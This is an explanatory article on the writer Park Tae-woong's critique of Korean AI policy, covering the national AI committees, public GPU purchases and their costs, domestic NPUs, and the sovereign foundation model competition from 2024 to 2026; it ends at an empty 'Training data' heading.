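# Park Tae-woong on Korea's national AI strategy, public compute and sovereign AI

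## Who Park Tae-woong is, and why Park says Korea must change its approach

Park Tae-woong (박태웅) is a South Korean technology writer. Park's *AI Lecture* books (박태웅의 AI 강의), published in editions of 2023, 2025 and 2026, explain artificial intelligence to general readers and set out what the Korean state should do about it. The later two editions appeared as successive governments each put the president at the head of a national AI committee and aimed to make Korea one of the world's top three AI countries. Park discusses money and chips, but the central complaint is about the habits of the state that spends the money.

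Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run and govern AI under its own control, without depending on foreign suppliers. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. People usually count it in GPUs, the chips that large models run on, most of which Nvidia makes. Korean firms make an alternative called NPUs, which are chips designed only for AI calculations. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that supports many services. AX is Korean policy shorthand for AI transformation, so public AX means rebuilding government work and public services around AI.

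### The books

Park worked in the technology industry before becoming known as an author. The title of an earlier book, 눈 떠보니 선진국, means roughly "We opened our eyes and were an advanced country", a phrase Park later reversed. Park's work also includes the Green Paper Forum (녹서포럼). A green paper is a document in which a government asks the public open questions before deciding on a policy.

The first *AI Lecture* came out in 2023, among the many books that followed ChatGPT, and explained deep learning, tokens and transformers to readers with no background. The 2025 edition, on sale by October 2024, is more than twice as long, judging by the description and extracts on a bookseller's page, Librairie Coréenne's *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*. Park added six trends, including AI as a kind of operating system for other software, smaller and cheaper models, and humanoid robots. Park also writes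 at length about the beliefs of the people who run AI companies, calls them an unelected super-elite, and worries that everyone else is adopting their ideas without noticing (p. 363). Park concludes that the world urgently needs international rules for AI development.

The third edition followed in spring 2026. Park begins it by reviewing how the six trends turned out, according to 김 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*. One forecast in the 2025 edition was specific enough to check: most software would probably connect to AI by the end of 2025 (p. 26). The new edition also has much more about Korea, including the government's independent foundation model project, an alliance of Korean humanoid-robot makers, and how public procurement and the school curriculum clash with AI.

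That last addition matters because the earlier policy chapters were somewhat short on specifics, according to the blogger recur in *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*. The blogger still liked that the chapters were included, which is rare in books about AI. This is only one reader's opinion, but changes to procurement rules and curricula are more specific than "stop thinking like a latecomer" because a ministry can make them by a given date.

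### The case against following

In the last lecture of the 2025 edition, Park asks how Korean society should respond to AI. In the subtitle, Park reverses the earlier book's title and offers suggestions for not waking up one day in an underdeveloped country.

Park argues that Korea grew rich by following others. Richer countries had already found out which technologies were worth having, and Korea had to master them quickly. But a country that has reached the front has no one left to follow, so it must decide for itself what its problems are. The bookseller translates one heading in this lecture as "A society that does not define justice", but the Korean word for justice, 정의, also means definition, and Park most likely meant a society that does not define things.

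The argument then turns to the state, which keeps its old habits. A government that learned to follow will go on looking for someone to follow, and the country can lose the place it has won. Park puts this as a warning on pages 395 and 396: unless the government changes its science and technology policy and gives up the latecomer's attitude and strategy, Korea may soon be a developing country again. (The English extract garbles the negation, but the context leaves little doubt about the sense.)

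The second step has a problem, because Korea is at the front as an economy but not in AI. In February 2025 the first presidential AI committee took up a plan for more computing power, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). The plan put Korean AI more than a year behind that of the United States, so Korea does have somebody to follow in AI. It also offered some encouragement to do so, since officials took the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as the start of a new phase of competition in which Korea had a chance.

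Park thinks Korea has to choose its own problems because a country at the front has no one left to copy. The government's present AI strategy committee, 국가인공지능전략위원회, starts from a different premise that supports the same conclusion. In its AI Action Plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), it concedes that a catch-up strategy alone has limits because the United States and China are so far ahead in technology, capital and market size (p. 18). The committee wants Korea to build on manufacturing and semiconductors and to lead in physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the world through robots and vehicles.

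It is less clear whether the committee has dropped the old habit. Its headline goal is still to reach a certain rank in a race that other countries began. It often starts from an American programme when it explains why Korea needs a new one. The case for a "K-Moonshot" science strategy opens with the US Genesis Mission, which links federal data, supercomputers and laboratories. The case for a National Superintelligence Institute opens with the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme that gives researchers shared AI infrastructure.

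The same remark could apply to Park, because the last lecture of the 2025 edition has sections on the Canadian government and on that same American scheme. Park could fairly answer that learning how other governments work is different from copying their decisions. But Park would then need a way to tell sensible borrowing from a latecomer's reflex. One possible test is whether a ministry wrote down the Korean problem before looking for a foreign model.

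### The universities example

In the closing pages, Park uses higher education as an example. Park writes that the United States, Germany and Britain became advanced countries and can attract talent from everywhere because they have world-class universities and research institutes. In Korea fewer than half of universities have even one basic science department, and people take it for granted that gifted doctoral students will go abroad.

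Sending the best students abroad is a good example of how a habit can continue after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. A latecomer should do this while the knowledge it needs is abroad, but it is an odd arrangement for a country that means to produce new knowledge.

It is much weaker evidence that Korea could fall back among developing countries. Rich countries can afford good universities, so some of the causation surely runs from wealth to universities, and high wages and immigration rules also draw talent. The count of departments measures how widely Korea spreads basic science, not how good the science is. A few strong physics faculties could do more for research than a weak one on every campus. The count also covers only one point in time. If departments have closed because fewer students apply, a new science policy may not bring them back.

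The point about doctoral students has a similar gap, since many who leave may return with training that cost Korea little. Judging the loss would require knowing the share who come back, the number of foreign researchers who choose Korea, and how both have changed over time. Even a poor result would show only that Korea was failing to lead in research. To show that Korea would lose its developed-country status, Park would need a further argument about income and industry, which Park does not make in the passage. The example does support the narrower claim that Korea relies on other countries' universities to train many of the people it would need to set its own research questions.

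### Korean AI policy, 2024 to 2026

Park's 2025 edition came out just as the current series of policies was beginning, so its criticism cannot be taken as a judgment of what followed. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the first Presidential Committee on AI on 26 September 2024. The committee had thirty members from outside government and ten at ministerial level, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Yoon set the "top three" goal and announced a National AI Computing Center that the state and private investors would fund together. The plan for computing power followed at the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025.

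The next government kept the goal and rebuilt the committee. President Lee Jae-myung's administration published 123 national tasks on 13 August 2025. 정, in *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*, counts 29 of them under innovation and the economy, a group that includes AI, science and the energy transition. On 4 September a presidential decree created the National AI Strategy Committee in place of Yoon's body. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), set the old and new rules side by side:

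| | Committee of 2024 | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | 1 | 3, with the one from outside government now full-time |
| Powers | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on whether ministries deliver |

Of the additions, the checks on delivery matter most for Park's complaint, because a strategy changes few habits if nobody monitors what ministries do with it. Shin & Kim expected the committee to move from giving advice to running strategy.

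The committee launched on 8 September 2025 and drafted the Action Plan in about a hundred meetings over three months. The final text, dated February 2026, covers 2026 to 2028 and divides 99 tasks into 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121 of them. The committee wanted 81 recommendations carried out by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year, together more than four-fifths of the total. Many of these are for a ministry to produce a plan or a bill, so the ministry can meet the deadline before anything changes for researchers or citizens.

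Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, left on 29 April that year, and Lim Moon-young, the committee's full-time vice chair, left on 6 May, according to *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* in the Electronic Times (박종진, 2026). Both left to run for the ruling party in the 3 June parliamentary by-elections. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, stood in as vice chair and reviewed first-quarter progress on the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (the headline misspells his name). Neither post had a permanent successor in early August.

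On 30 August the president's office named Ha vice chair and chose Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament from a smaller party, as the new AI secretary. According to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, Lee is meant to coordinate ministries from the president's office, Ha to work on long-term strategy at the committee, and Bae's ministry to carry out the projects. People in the industry told 장 that the three could review the same projects if their roles became unclear.

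All three had worked in corporate AI or technology, at Google, Naver Cloud and LG's AI research institute. Yoon had picked a university president as vice chair in 2024 and professors to head three of the five subcommittees. These appointments are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the universities Park discusses are only one of the places where Korea might learn to set its own questions.

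In Ha's first remarks in the job, on 31 August, Ha said Korea had to keep building its own AI because export controls on the most advanced models could come back at any time. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*, reports that Ha pointed to US controls in June on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha also wanted a review of whether the independent foundation model project still served its purpose. A week later, at the committee's first anniversary, Ha shifted the emphasis to services, saying that after a year of laying foundations the committee now owed people changes they could feel, for instance in handling petitions and taxes, as 박종진 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*. On 6 November the committee approved a common framework for ministries that draft AI laws and enlarged its set of task forces, according to 박종진 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법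 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*.

Park's role in this structure affects how one reads the criticism. Public AX is one of the Action Plan's twelve areas, and the committee prepared the plan through eight subcommittees and several task forces. If Park headed the subcommittee for public AX, then a critic of how the state buys technology also helped write the state's response. The dated accounts don't show whether Park did. Park was not among the subcommittee heads of September 2024, but those belonged to Yoon's committee. 김, writing in March 2026, calls Park "chair" (의장) without naming the body, and 장 discusses the August appointments without mentioning Park or the subcommittees. This is too little evidence to date a term of office or to tell whether one continued under Ha. It also doesn't justify treating the Action Plan as Park's programme, or presenting Park as only an outside observer.

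## Paying for computing power with public money

Park's interest in compute starts from the cost of training large AI models, which few organisations can afford. In the 2025 edition of *AI Lecture*, Park cites an estimate that training ChatGPT cost 3.7 trillion won. Park adds that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, using as much electricity as thousands of households (p. 196). The book's lecture on the harms of AI has a section headed "natural monopolies", according to the contents list at Librairie Coréenne, and Park later warns that an unelected elite may monopolise the development of AI (p. 363).

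Park's figure of 3.7 trillion won looks too high for one model. The Korean government estimated in February 2025 that 10,000 H100s would cost about 0.8 trillion won. At that price, 3.7 trillion won would buy about 46,000. The figure more likely covers a company's spending over a longer period.

A natural monopoly is an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, usually because starting up is expensive and each further unit costs little. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) list three reasons people give for calling AI a natural monopoly: training is expensive while answering a question is cheap, more users bring more data and so better models, and a few companies already dominate the market. Goldstein and Salib reject the conclusion, and Park's own book gives a reason to agree with them. Meta paid to develop Llama 3.1 and then released it for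 others to use, claiming that it beat leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic (p. 181).

Park doesn't need the strong claim that AI is a natural monopoly. Governments usually respond to a natural monopoly by regulating its prices or owning it. Buying chips for universities and startups makes sense because newcomers can't afford to enter, which is a weaker claim. Park also complains that OpenAI stopped disclosing the size, data and hardware of its models (p. 239). Outside researchers with their own compute would depend less on such companies.

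Park cites these costs to argue that models will have to get smaller. If that is right, a state that buys thousands of top-end chips may be buying them for a stage of AI development that the industry is about to leave.

DeepSeek announced that it had built its R1 model with only 2,000 H800s, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Korea had 1,961 H100s in 2023. The National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) concluded that this was too few, since one Chinese company had used about as many chips as the whole of Korea owned. One could also conclude that Korea already had enough, but the committee's reading is fair because no single Korean team could use them all. Korea's problem is therefore partly one of allocation, and buying more chips helps only if somebody decides who gets a lot of them.

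### Canada and the United States

Park's closing lecture gives two foreign examples, of which Canada's serves companies as well as researchers. In 2024 Canada announced C$2 billion over five years to expand compute for its researchers and AI companies, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* (2025). Part of this support is the AI Compute Access Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to C$300 million to help small and medium-sized firms get computing power, according to Aird & Berlis' *Canada's AI Compute Strategy*. A separate programme pays for infrastructure inside Canada. Compute under Canadian control was still one of the two main areas of federal AI investment at the end of 2025, according to *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* (Burns, Reingold and colleagues, 2025).

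The US National Science Foundation opened the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies provide computing time, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contribute computing and software. Researchers and teachers apply with a project proposal. The scheme is for research and education, so it does little for companies that want to train commercial models. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre.

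After these examples, Park turns to what the Korean government should and shouldn't do. The extracts at Librairie Coréenne cover science policy and universities, but don't include a number of GPUs or a budget for Korea. The targets and sums that follow are the government's and don't indicate what Park would have spent.

### What Korea bought

The February 2025 plan had three stages. The state would first rent more chips from cloud companies and a public data centre in Gwangju. It would then obtain the equivalent of 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of the year and 18,000 by mid-2026, with a new national supercomputer supplying the other 8,000. Eventually, a National AI Computing Center would take over. Officials arrived at 10,000 by assuming that a company needs 2,000 H100s to develop its own model and that ten companies would each have that many for half a year.

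In April the government requested 1.46 trillion won for the 10,000 GPUs in its follow-up plan, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025). That is 146 million won per GPU, compared with 80 million in the February estimate. The two prices aren't directly comparable because the April plan included servers and a system for sharing the chips, and it left the type of chip open. Renting was also expensive. The government set aside 157.6 billion won to rent at least 2,000 chips for its model-building teams during 2025, or up to 79 million won per chip.

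The money eventually secured 13,136 GPUs, at about 111 million won each. According to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), the science ministry spread them across Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. Under the April plan, these companies would install the chips in their own data centres, but a public body, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, would own the chips. Hyun-chul Kim, who heads the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, says the companies buy the chips and the government leases capacity from them. Ownership will matter when the agreements end, because officials were considering moving the chips to the new centre.

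By August 2025 the science minister was aiming for up to 37,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 and 50,000 two or three years before the original 2030 target, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyung Hoon*. 최 (2026) reported in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* that the ministry opened a second tender in March 2026, worth about 2 trillion won, and let foreign companies compete. In September the AI strategy committee announced that Korea had secured more than 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*.

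| Project | Cost | GPUs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase, 2025 | 1.46 trillion won | 13,136 | At three cloud companies |
| Second purchase, 2026 | About 2 trillion won | More than 10,000 | Secured by September 2026 |
| Sixth national supercomputer | 448 billion won | About 8,500 | Planned to open in the first half of 2026 |
| National AI Computing Center | 2.4 trillion won, public and private | Target of 15,000 by 2028 | Groundbreaking in August 2026 |

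The first three rows add up to more than 31,000 chips. Whether Korea reaches 37,000 depends on how far the second purchase exceeded 10,000, and on whether "secured" means the chips will be running by the end of the year. In July, the ministry was already considering extending the purchase programme and asked cloud companies how many more GPUs they could house, 최 (2026) reported in *정부, '소버린 AI' 핵심 GPU 확보 총력전… 3조 투입 사업 연장 검토*.

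The National AI Computing Center has faced more difficulties. In April 2025 officials expected it to open by 2027. After two tenders failed, the government cut the public stake from 51 percent to less than 30 percent, according to Kim. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports that a consortium led by Samsung SDS won the project and broke ground in Haenam, in the south-west, on 3 August 2026. At the ceremony the ministry and the operator said the 15,000 GPUs were a target from the planning stage and left the choice of chip open, according to Money Today (2026).

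Leaving the choice of chip open is sensible when a chip may be out of date before the data center is ready, but it makes the target hard to judge. The original plan was for capacity equal to at least 15,000 H100s, which far fewer newer chips could provide. A useful progress report would give total computing capacity as well as the number of chips.

### What 10,000 GPUs can train

Park's comparison with Llama 3.1 gives a way to check what the first purchase was worth. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a small piece of text). The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

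6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This matches Meta's published total. An H100 in a large cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated maximum. So 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take 9.5 million seconds, or about 110 days, to reach that total. Meta's 16,000 would take about 69 days.

The February plan compares 54 days for Meta's run with the 120 days a Korean company needed to train a model less than a tenth of the size on 512 H100s. The 54-day figure seems to be a misunderstanding, because Meta used it for a period in which its engineers counted interruptions to training, not for the whole run. The gap in resources is still enormous.

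The run would take 110 days only if one team got all the chips. With the 2,000 H100s that officials thought one company needed, it would take 550 days, but the plan allowed each company half a year. In that time, a team could do about a third of Llama's training, roughly four times what the Korean company could do with its 512 chips. The real times would be shorter because part of the first purchase is B200s, which are more than twice as fast, but a team also needs compute for experiments and failed runs.

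Leading companies have used far more computing power since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, roughly 13 times as many as Llama 3.1. The 10,000 H100s would need four years to do that. The first purchase could therefore give several Korean teams a serious chance to build good models, but it wouldn't provide enough computing power to try to reach the frontier through scale alone.

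### Who gets the chips, and for how long

Companies and researchers apply for the state's GPUs through a shared platform that the ministry planned with the three cloud companies. A project can keep its allocation for up to 12 months, and industry pays 5 to 10 percent of the market price, according to Kim. Users outside the big model projects mostly get virtual slices of a data centre. The model teams choose from the same public stock, and four of them started using GPUs at NHN Cloud in August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud*.

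Twelve months of access is enough for a training run but awkward for a doctoral project that lasts several years, or for a startup that must keep serving customers after its subsidized compute ends. The limit gives more applicants a turn, but the state could keep that benefit and still renew projects that use their chips well.

Many projects seem not to use their chips fully. 남 and 한 (2026) reported on 1 October, in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, that about 70 percent of the GPUs in the government's high-performance computing support programme ran at less than half their capacity. Some idle time is normal, because developers stop to fix code and prepare data. The figure also covers only one support programme, which began by renting chips for small companies, and may not reflect how the model teams use theirs. Still, somebody who pays a twentieth of the price has little reason to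 hand back a chip between experiments. The obvious remedy is for the platform to lend idle chips to the next person in the queue.

Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, called the GPU supply its most effective achievement of the year and said startup founders were delighted, according to Money Today. Their delight is evidence of demand at a heavily subsidised price, but the ministry would learn more from what the founders built with the GPUs.

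### Domestic chips and electricity

Kim's larger objection is that the state is buying chips for training when much of the demand is moving to inference, the work of running a finished model. A hospital reading scans or a factory looking for faults needs quick answers close to where it collects the data, not a cluster built for giant models. Korean firms such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions make NPUs for inference. Kim concedes that these are behind foreign chips in performance and software, but argues that they will improve only if real customers use them.

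The subsidy makes such customers hard to find. If a startup can get a GPU for a tenth of the market price, a Korean NPU that does the same job for half the market price is still five times as expensive. GPUs can also run finished models, so the startup loses nothing by taking the cheaper offer. The state could remove this distortion by giving users credit to spend on either kind of chip. Canada's fund at least starts from users' need for compute, though that alone wouldn't guarantee Korean NPU makers any business.

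Official commitments to NPUs have weakened. The February 2025 plan aimed for domestic chips to make up 50 percent of the new center by 2030. In April this became a maximum of 50 percent, and after the tenders failed, the government dropped the clause requiring domestic chips, according to Kim. The Asia Business Daily's *Two-Track Strategy* (2026) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, has since described a "two-track" policy of adopting GPUs on a large scale while building a market for NPUs.

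A better test began in September 2026, when the government decided to run civil servants' generative AI and some specialised AI agents on domestic NPUs and compare their performance and cost with GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. This is close to the real workload and published comparison that Kim asked for. It would be more useful than a quota if the government publishes the cases where NPUs perform worse or cost more.

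Where the center draws its electricity matters as much as how much it uses. At up to 700 watts each, 10,000 H200s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, which is little for a national grid. But the Seoul area accounts for about 78 percent of Korean data centers' electricity use, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Looks to Canadian Energy to Fuel its AI Ambitions*. Building in Haenam avoids adding to that load. The February plan also included a promise to review the center's effect on the grid within 60 days, compared with at least 150 days for earlier reviews.

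Ha wants data centres to use power generated nearby, and would require operators to give something back for public help with land, power and taxes. In a speech on 2 September, Ha suggested that operators buy Korean chips and offer cheap compute to local schools, startups and research institutes (최효경, 2026, *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"*). Kim would go further and put small inference centres in closed schools and ageing industrial estates. Reusing these sites would save on land, but Kim accepts that they would need new power, cooling and communications equipment.

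### A public share in the winners

Taxpayers who cover most of a company's compute costs may reasonably ask what they get if the company becomes rich. Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party, gave one answer in a broadcast by the party's think tank on 2 March 2025. He imagined a Korean company like Nvidia with 70 percent of its shares in private hands and 30 percent belonging to citizens, who might then depend less on taxes.

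According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*, Park moderated the discussion as head of the think tank's Collective Intelligence Center, and Ha was one of the guests. When Lee asked whether the current system of mass production would last, Park brought up a "solar pension", and Lee took up the idea of citizens sharing income from renewable energy. The report attributes the 30 percent proposal to Lee alone. Park's remark shows an interest in public dividends but does not endorse a stake in an AI company.

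Conservative politicians attacked the idea at once (Ahn, 2025, *K-Nvidia*). Lee Jun-seok, a member of parliament from a small conservative party, argued that no company would want to do business in a country that took 30 percent of its shares after it succeeded. He also pointed out that founders' stakes shrink as companies issue new shares, and gave the example of Jensen Huang, whose holding in Nvidia had fallen from 20 percent to 3.5 percent. The Democratic Party cited the chipmaker TSMC, in which the Taiwanese government's stake began at 48 percent and is now about 6.4 percent.

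The TSMC example weakens the 30 percent figure more than it weakens the principle. Taiwan invested $100 million in 1987, and its remaining stake was worth about $57 billion in March 2025. But that stake paid less than $1 billion a year in dividends, far too little to replace taxes in Korea, which collected about $231 billion. The state could also sell its shares, but only once. TSMC succeeded, whereas a fund would also have to pay for companies that fail, and nobody knows in advance which Korean firm deserves the money.

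The government kept the "K-Nvidia" name for a more ordinary investment plan. In March 2026 it promised 50 trillion won over five years for AI and semiconductors through its National Growth Fund, including investment in Korean NPU makers. A state bank that buys shares early, at the price other investors pay, avoids Lee Jun-seok's first objection. The public earns a return only if the firms find customers, and the state competes for those customers by offering its own cheap GPUs.

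## Korean data, Korean models and the role of Naver and other firms

Some of the state's GPUs go to teams that build Korean foundation models. According to 김's review, Park explains in the 2026 edition of *AI Lecture* how the independent foundation model project is going and why it matters. 김 praises Park's insight but doesn't report Park's verdict on the project. The 2025 edition came out before the project began, but it contains a longer argument about who controls AI.

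### Unelected leaders and open models

Park objects to the "unelected super-elite" partly because of their beliefs. The lecture has a section on longtermism (the view that people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions), effective altruism, and effective accelerationism, which favours the fastest possible technological progress. Park also recalls a March 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, which called for a pause in large AI experiments and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders (p. 283).

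Park proposes international rules. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, Park doesn't argue that Korea needs its own model, which would require a separate argument. The executives of LG and SK Telecom are unelected too. A Korean model would give users another set of owners to choose from, which has some value, but it wouldn't give the public more say over what any of the owners do. Rules could, though Korea can't write them alone and the countries with the strongest companies have the least reason to agree. Park sees the companies as a further obstacle, because they sometimes call for regulation but are reluctant to bear its cost (p. 347).

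Park is enthusiastic about open-source software. Once somebody has written good code for drawing a chart, nobody else has to write it again, and Park credits this sharing for the industry's speed (p. 179). Park sees the same movement in AI and gives Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example.

Llama is open in a narrower sense than the charting code. Meta published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run or adapt it. But Meta didn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what went into it. People often call such models "open-weight". Park's complaint about OpenAI's secrecy also applies to Meta's training data.

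### Data, models or the whole technology

"Sovereign AI" can mean that a country controls its data, its models or the whole technology behind them, and these goals differ enormously in cost.

Sovereignty over data means keeping sensitive information in Korea and under Korean law. It is the cheapest of the three, since a hospital or ministry can run somebody else's open-weight model on its own servers. This prevents leaks but gives Korea no say in the model's next version. Stopping sensitive data from leaving the country, which the newspaper 헤럴드경제 describes as the main security argument for sovereign AI, doesn't by itself require a Korean model.

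Building models in Korea costs far more than using foreign ones, and the cost recurs with each new generation. In return, Korea decides what goes into the training data and which languages the model handles well, and no foreign company can withdraw the model. Korean developers still depend on Nvidia for chips.

Controlling the whole technology would also remove that dependence, but probably no single country can do so. The state-funded research institute ETRI compares national strategies in seven areas: data, models, computing, services, governance, energy and capital. Korea is strong in memory chips but weak in several of the other areas. ETRI also makes an economic case for trying, because Korea could otherwise keep paying foreign companies high fees for a technology that every industry uses.

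Naver, the company behind Korea's main search engine, has promoted sovereign AI the longest. NAVER Cloud (2026) defines it as independently developing and operating the AI that best understands a country's language, culture and values. In the same statement, the company announced that it was joining an Nvidia-led coalition to develop models, so its definition of independence allows considerable foreign help. Naver has also released three small versions of its HyperCLOVA X model for commercial use, according to 비즈한국's *Naver's HyperCLOVA X Goes Open Source*.

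Ha Jung-woo used to run AI at Naver and was the country's most vocal advocate of sovereign AI, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025). As vice chair of the AI strategy committee, Ha now uses a wider definition. In a speech on 2 September, reported by 최효경, Ha said that a model with good Korean was only part of sovereign AI, which runs from electricity to everyday use. Ha argued that Korea can't do all of this, so it should build the capabilities it chooses and fill the gaps with foreign partners on its own terms. This approach is realistic, but almost any outcome would satisfy it unless the committee lists which capabilities Korea must have.

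Park doesn't choose between these levels in the extracts from the 2025 edition. Park does ask for better science departments, which would help Korea build models and chips, but this request leaves open how many of either the state should pay for.

### How the project chooses its teams

The government began with five teams and 530 billion won, according to TeckNexus' *South Korea Sovereign AI Strategy*. The teams were consortia led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (a games company's subsidiary) and the startup Upstage. ETRI joined NC AI's consortium and started work in August 2025. The government planned to review the teams every six months, drop the weakest and concentrate the money on the rest until two remained.

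The teams also had to show that their models were their own. Developers call a model "from scratch" when they start with random weights and do all the training themselves. They can usually use a published design, because a design contains no learned knowledge, but not another company's trained weights, because that company has already done some of the training.

In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI from the project. Naver Cloud reportedly failed the independence test because its model used an image encoder from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model can work with. 김's review of Park's 2026 edition, published two months later, mentions the project but not Naver.

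Whether the decision was sensible depends on what the project is for. The ban adds little protection against a foreign cut-off, because Alibaba can't switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. But if the aim is to have Korean engineers who can build every part of a model, a team that borrows a difficult part hasn't shown that it can build that part. That aim seems a good enough reason to measure teams this way, but a company that wanted the best product would often borrow.

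The ministry then called for more teams and added Motif Technologies, as 정 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*. The small research company's model later scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. That was the best result of any Korean model, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. The ministry still dropped Motif on 18 August and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

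The scores in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, help to explain how this could happen:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User review | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The Artificial Analysis index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and tests by a public agency supplied the rest. A team could lead by four points on the benchmarks and lose that entire lead in the user review. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif had done less well on usability but that no single part of the evaluation had decided the result. Both can be true if the totals were close.

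The ministry kept each team's scores private, saying that publication might harm the companies, so nobody outside can check them. Some people had accused teams of tuning their models to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry also answered suspicions that a panel of 185 members of the public had affected the elimination. The panel's votes were worth ten points and didn't change which team was eliminated.

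Motif objected to the result. The ministry can reasonably count usability, since a model that nobody wants to use is a poor return on public money. But the ability to train a strong model is scarce, while a company can improve an awkward product fairly quickly. A competition meant to build that ability should probably give it more weight.

### How far behind the models are

*독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reports that, according to ministry officials, Motif's model came close to those of the leading global companies on difficult coding and agent tests. The surviving teams are quickly enlarging their models. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's second entry has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and that its average over 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points. LG also greatly enlarged its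 model and admitted that its gains might look modest for now. Upstage plans to offer its model to the public through the web portal Daum.

The teams compare less well on resources. For the current stage, each gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months, which would cost about 40 billion won to rent. By the arithmetic used earlier for Llama 3.1, that is enough for roughly a third of Llama's training run and less than a thirtieth of the computing used for Grok 4 in 2025. The companies can add their own chips, but they would need a great many to close the gap.

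The government has more or less accepted this point. In October 2026 Ryu said that handing out chips a thousand at a time wouldn't produce a frontier model, and announced a separate "frontier AI" programme with about 4.7 trillion won of public investment, almost nine times the original project's budget. Private investors are supposed to put in a similar amount. Ryu still called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Ryu's target is a model about as good as China's best open ones. 박 reports the more ambitious goal of surpassing the open models of Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

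*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to invite bids in December, once parliament had passed the budget, and to choose whom to fund around February 2027. The original project's third evaluation, which will leave two teams, falls in the same month. Ryu wants to open the new programme to companies outside the project, including startups, while giving the two finalists some credit for getting that far. It is hard to do both fairly, because a large advantage for the finalists would shut out Motif and Naver, while a small one would give the winners little reward for eighteen months of competition.

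### Training data

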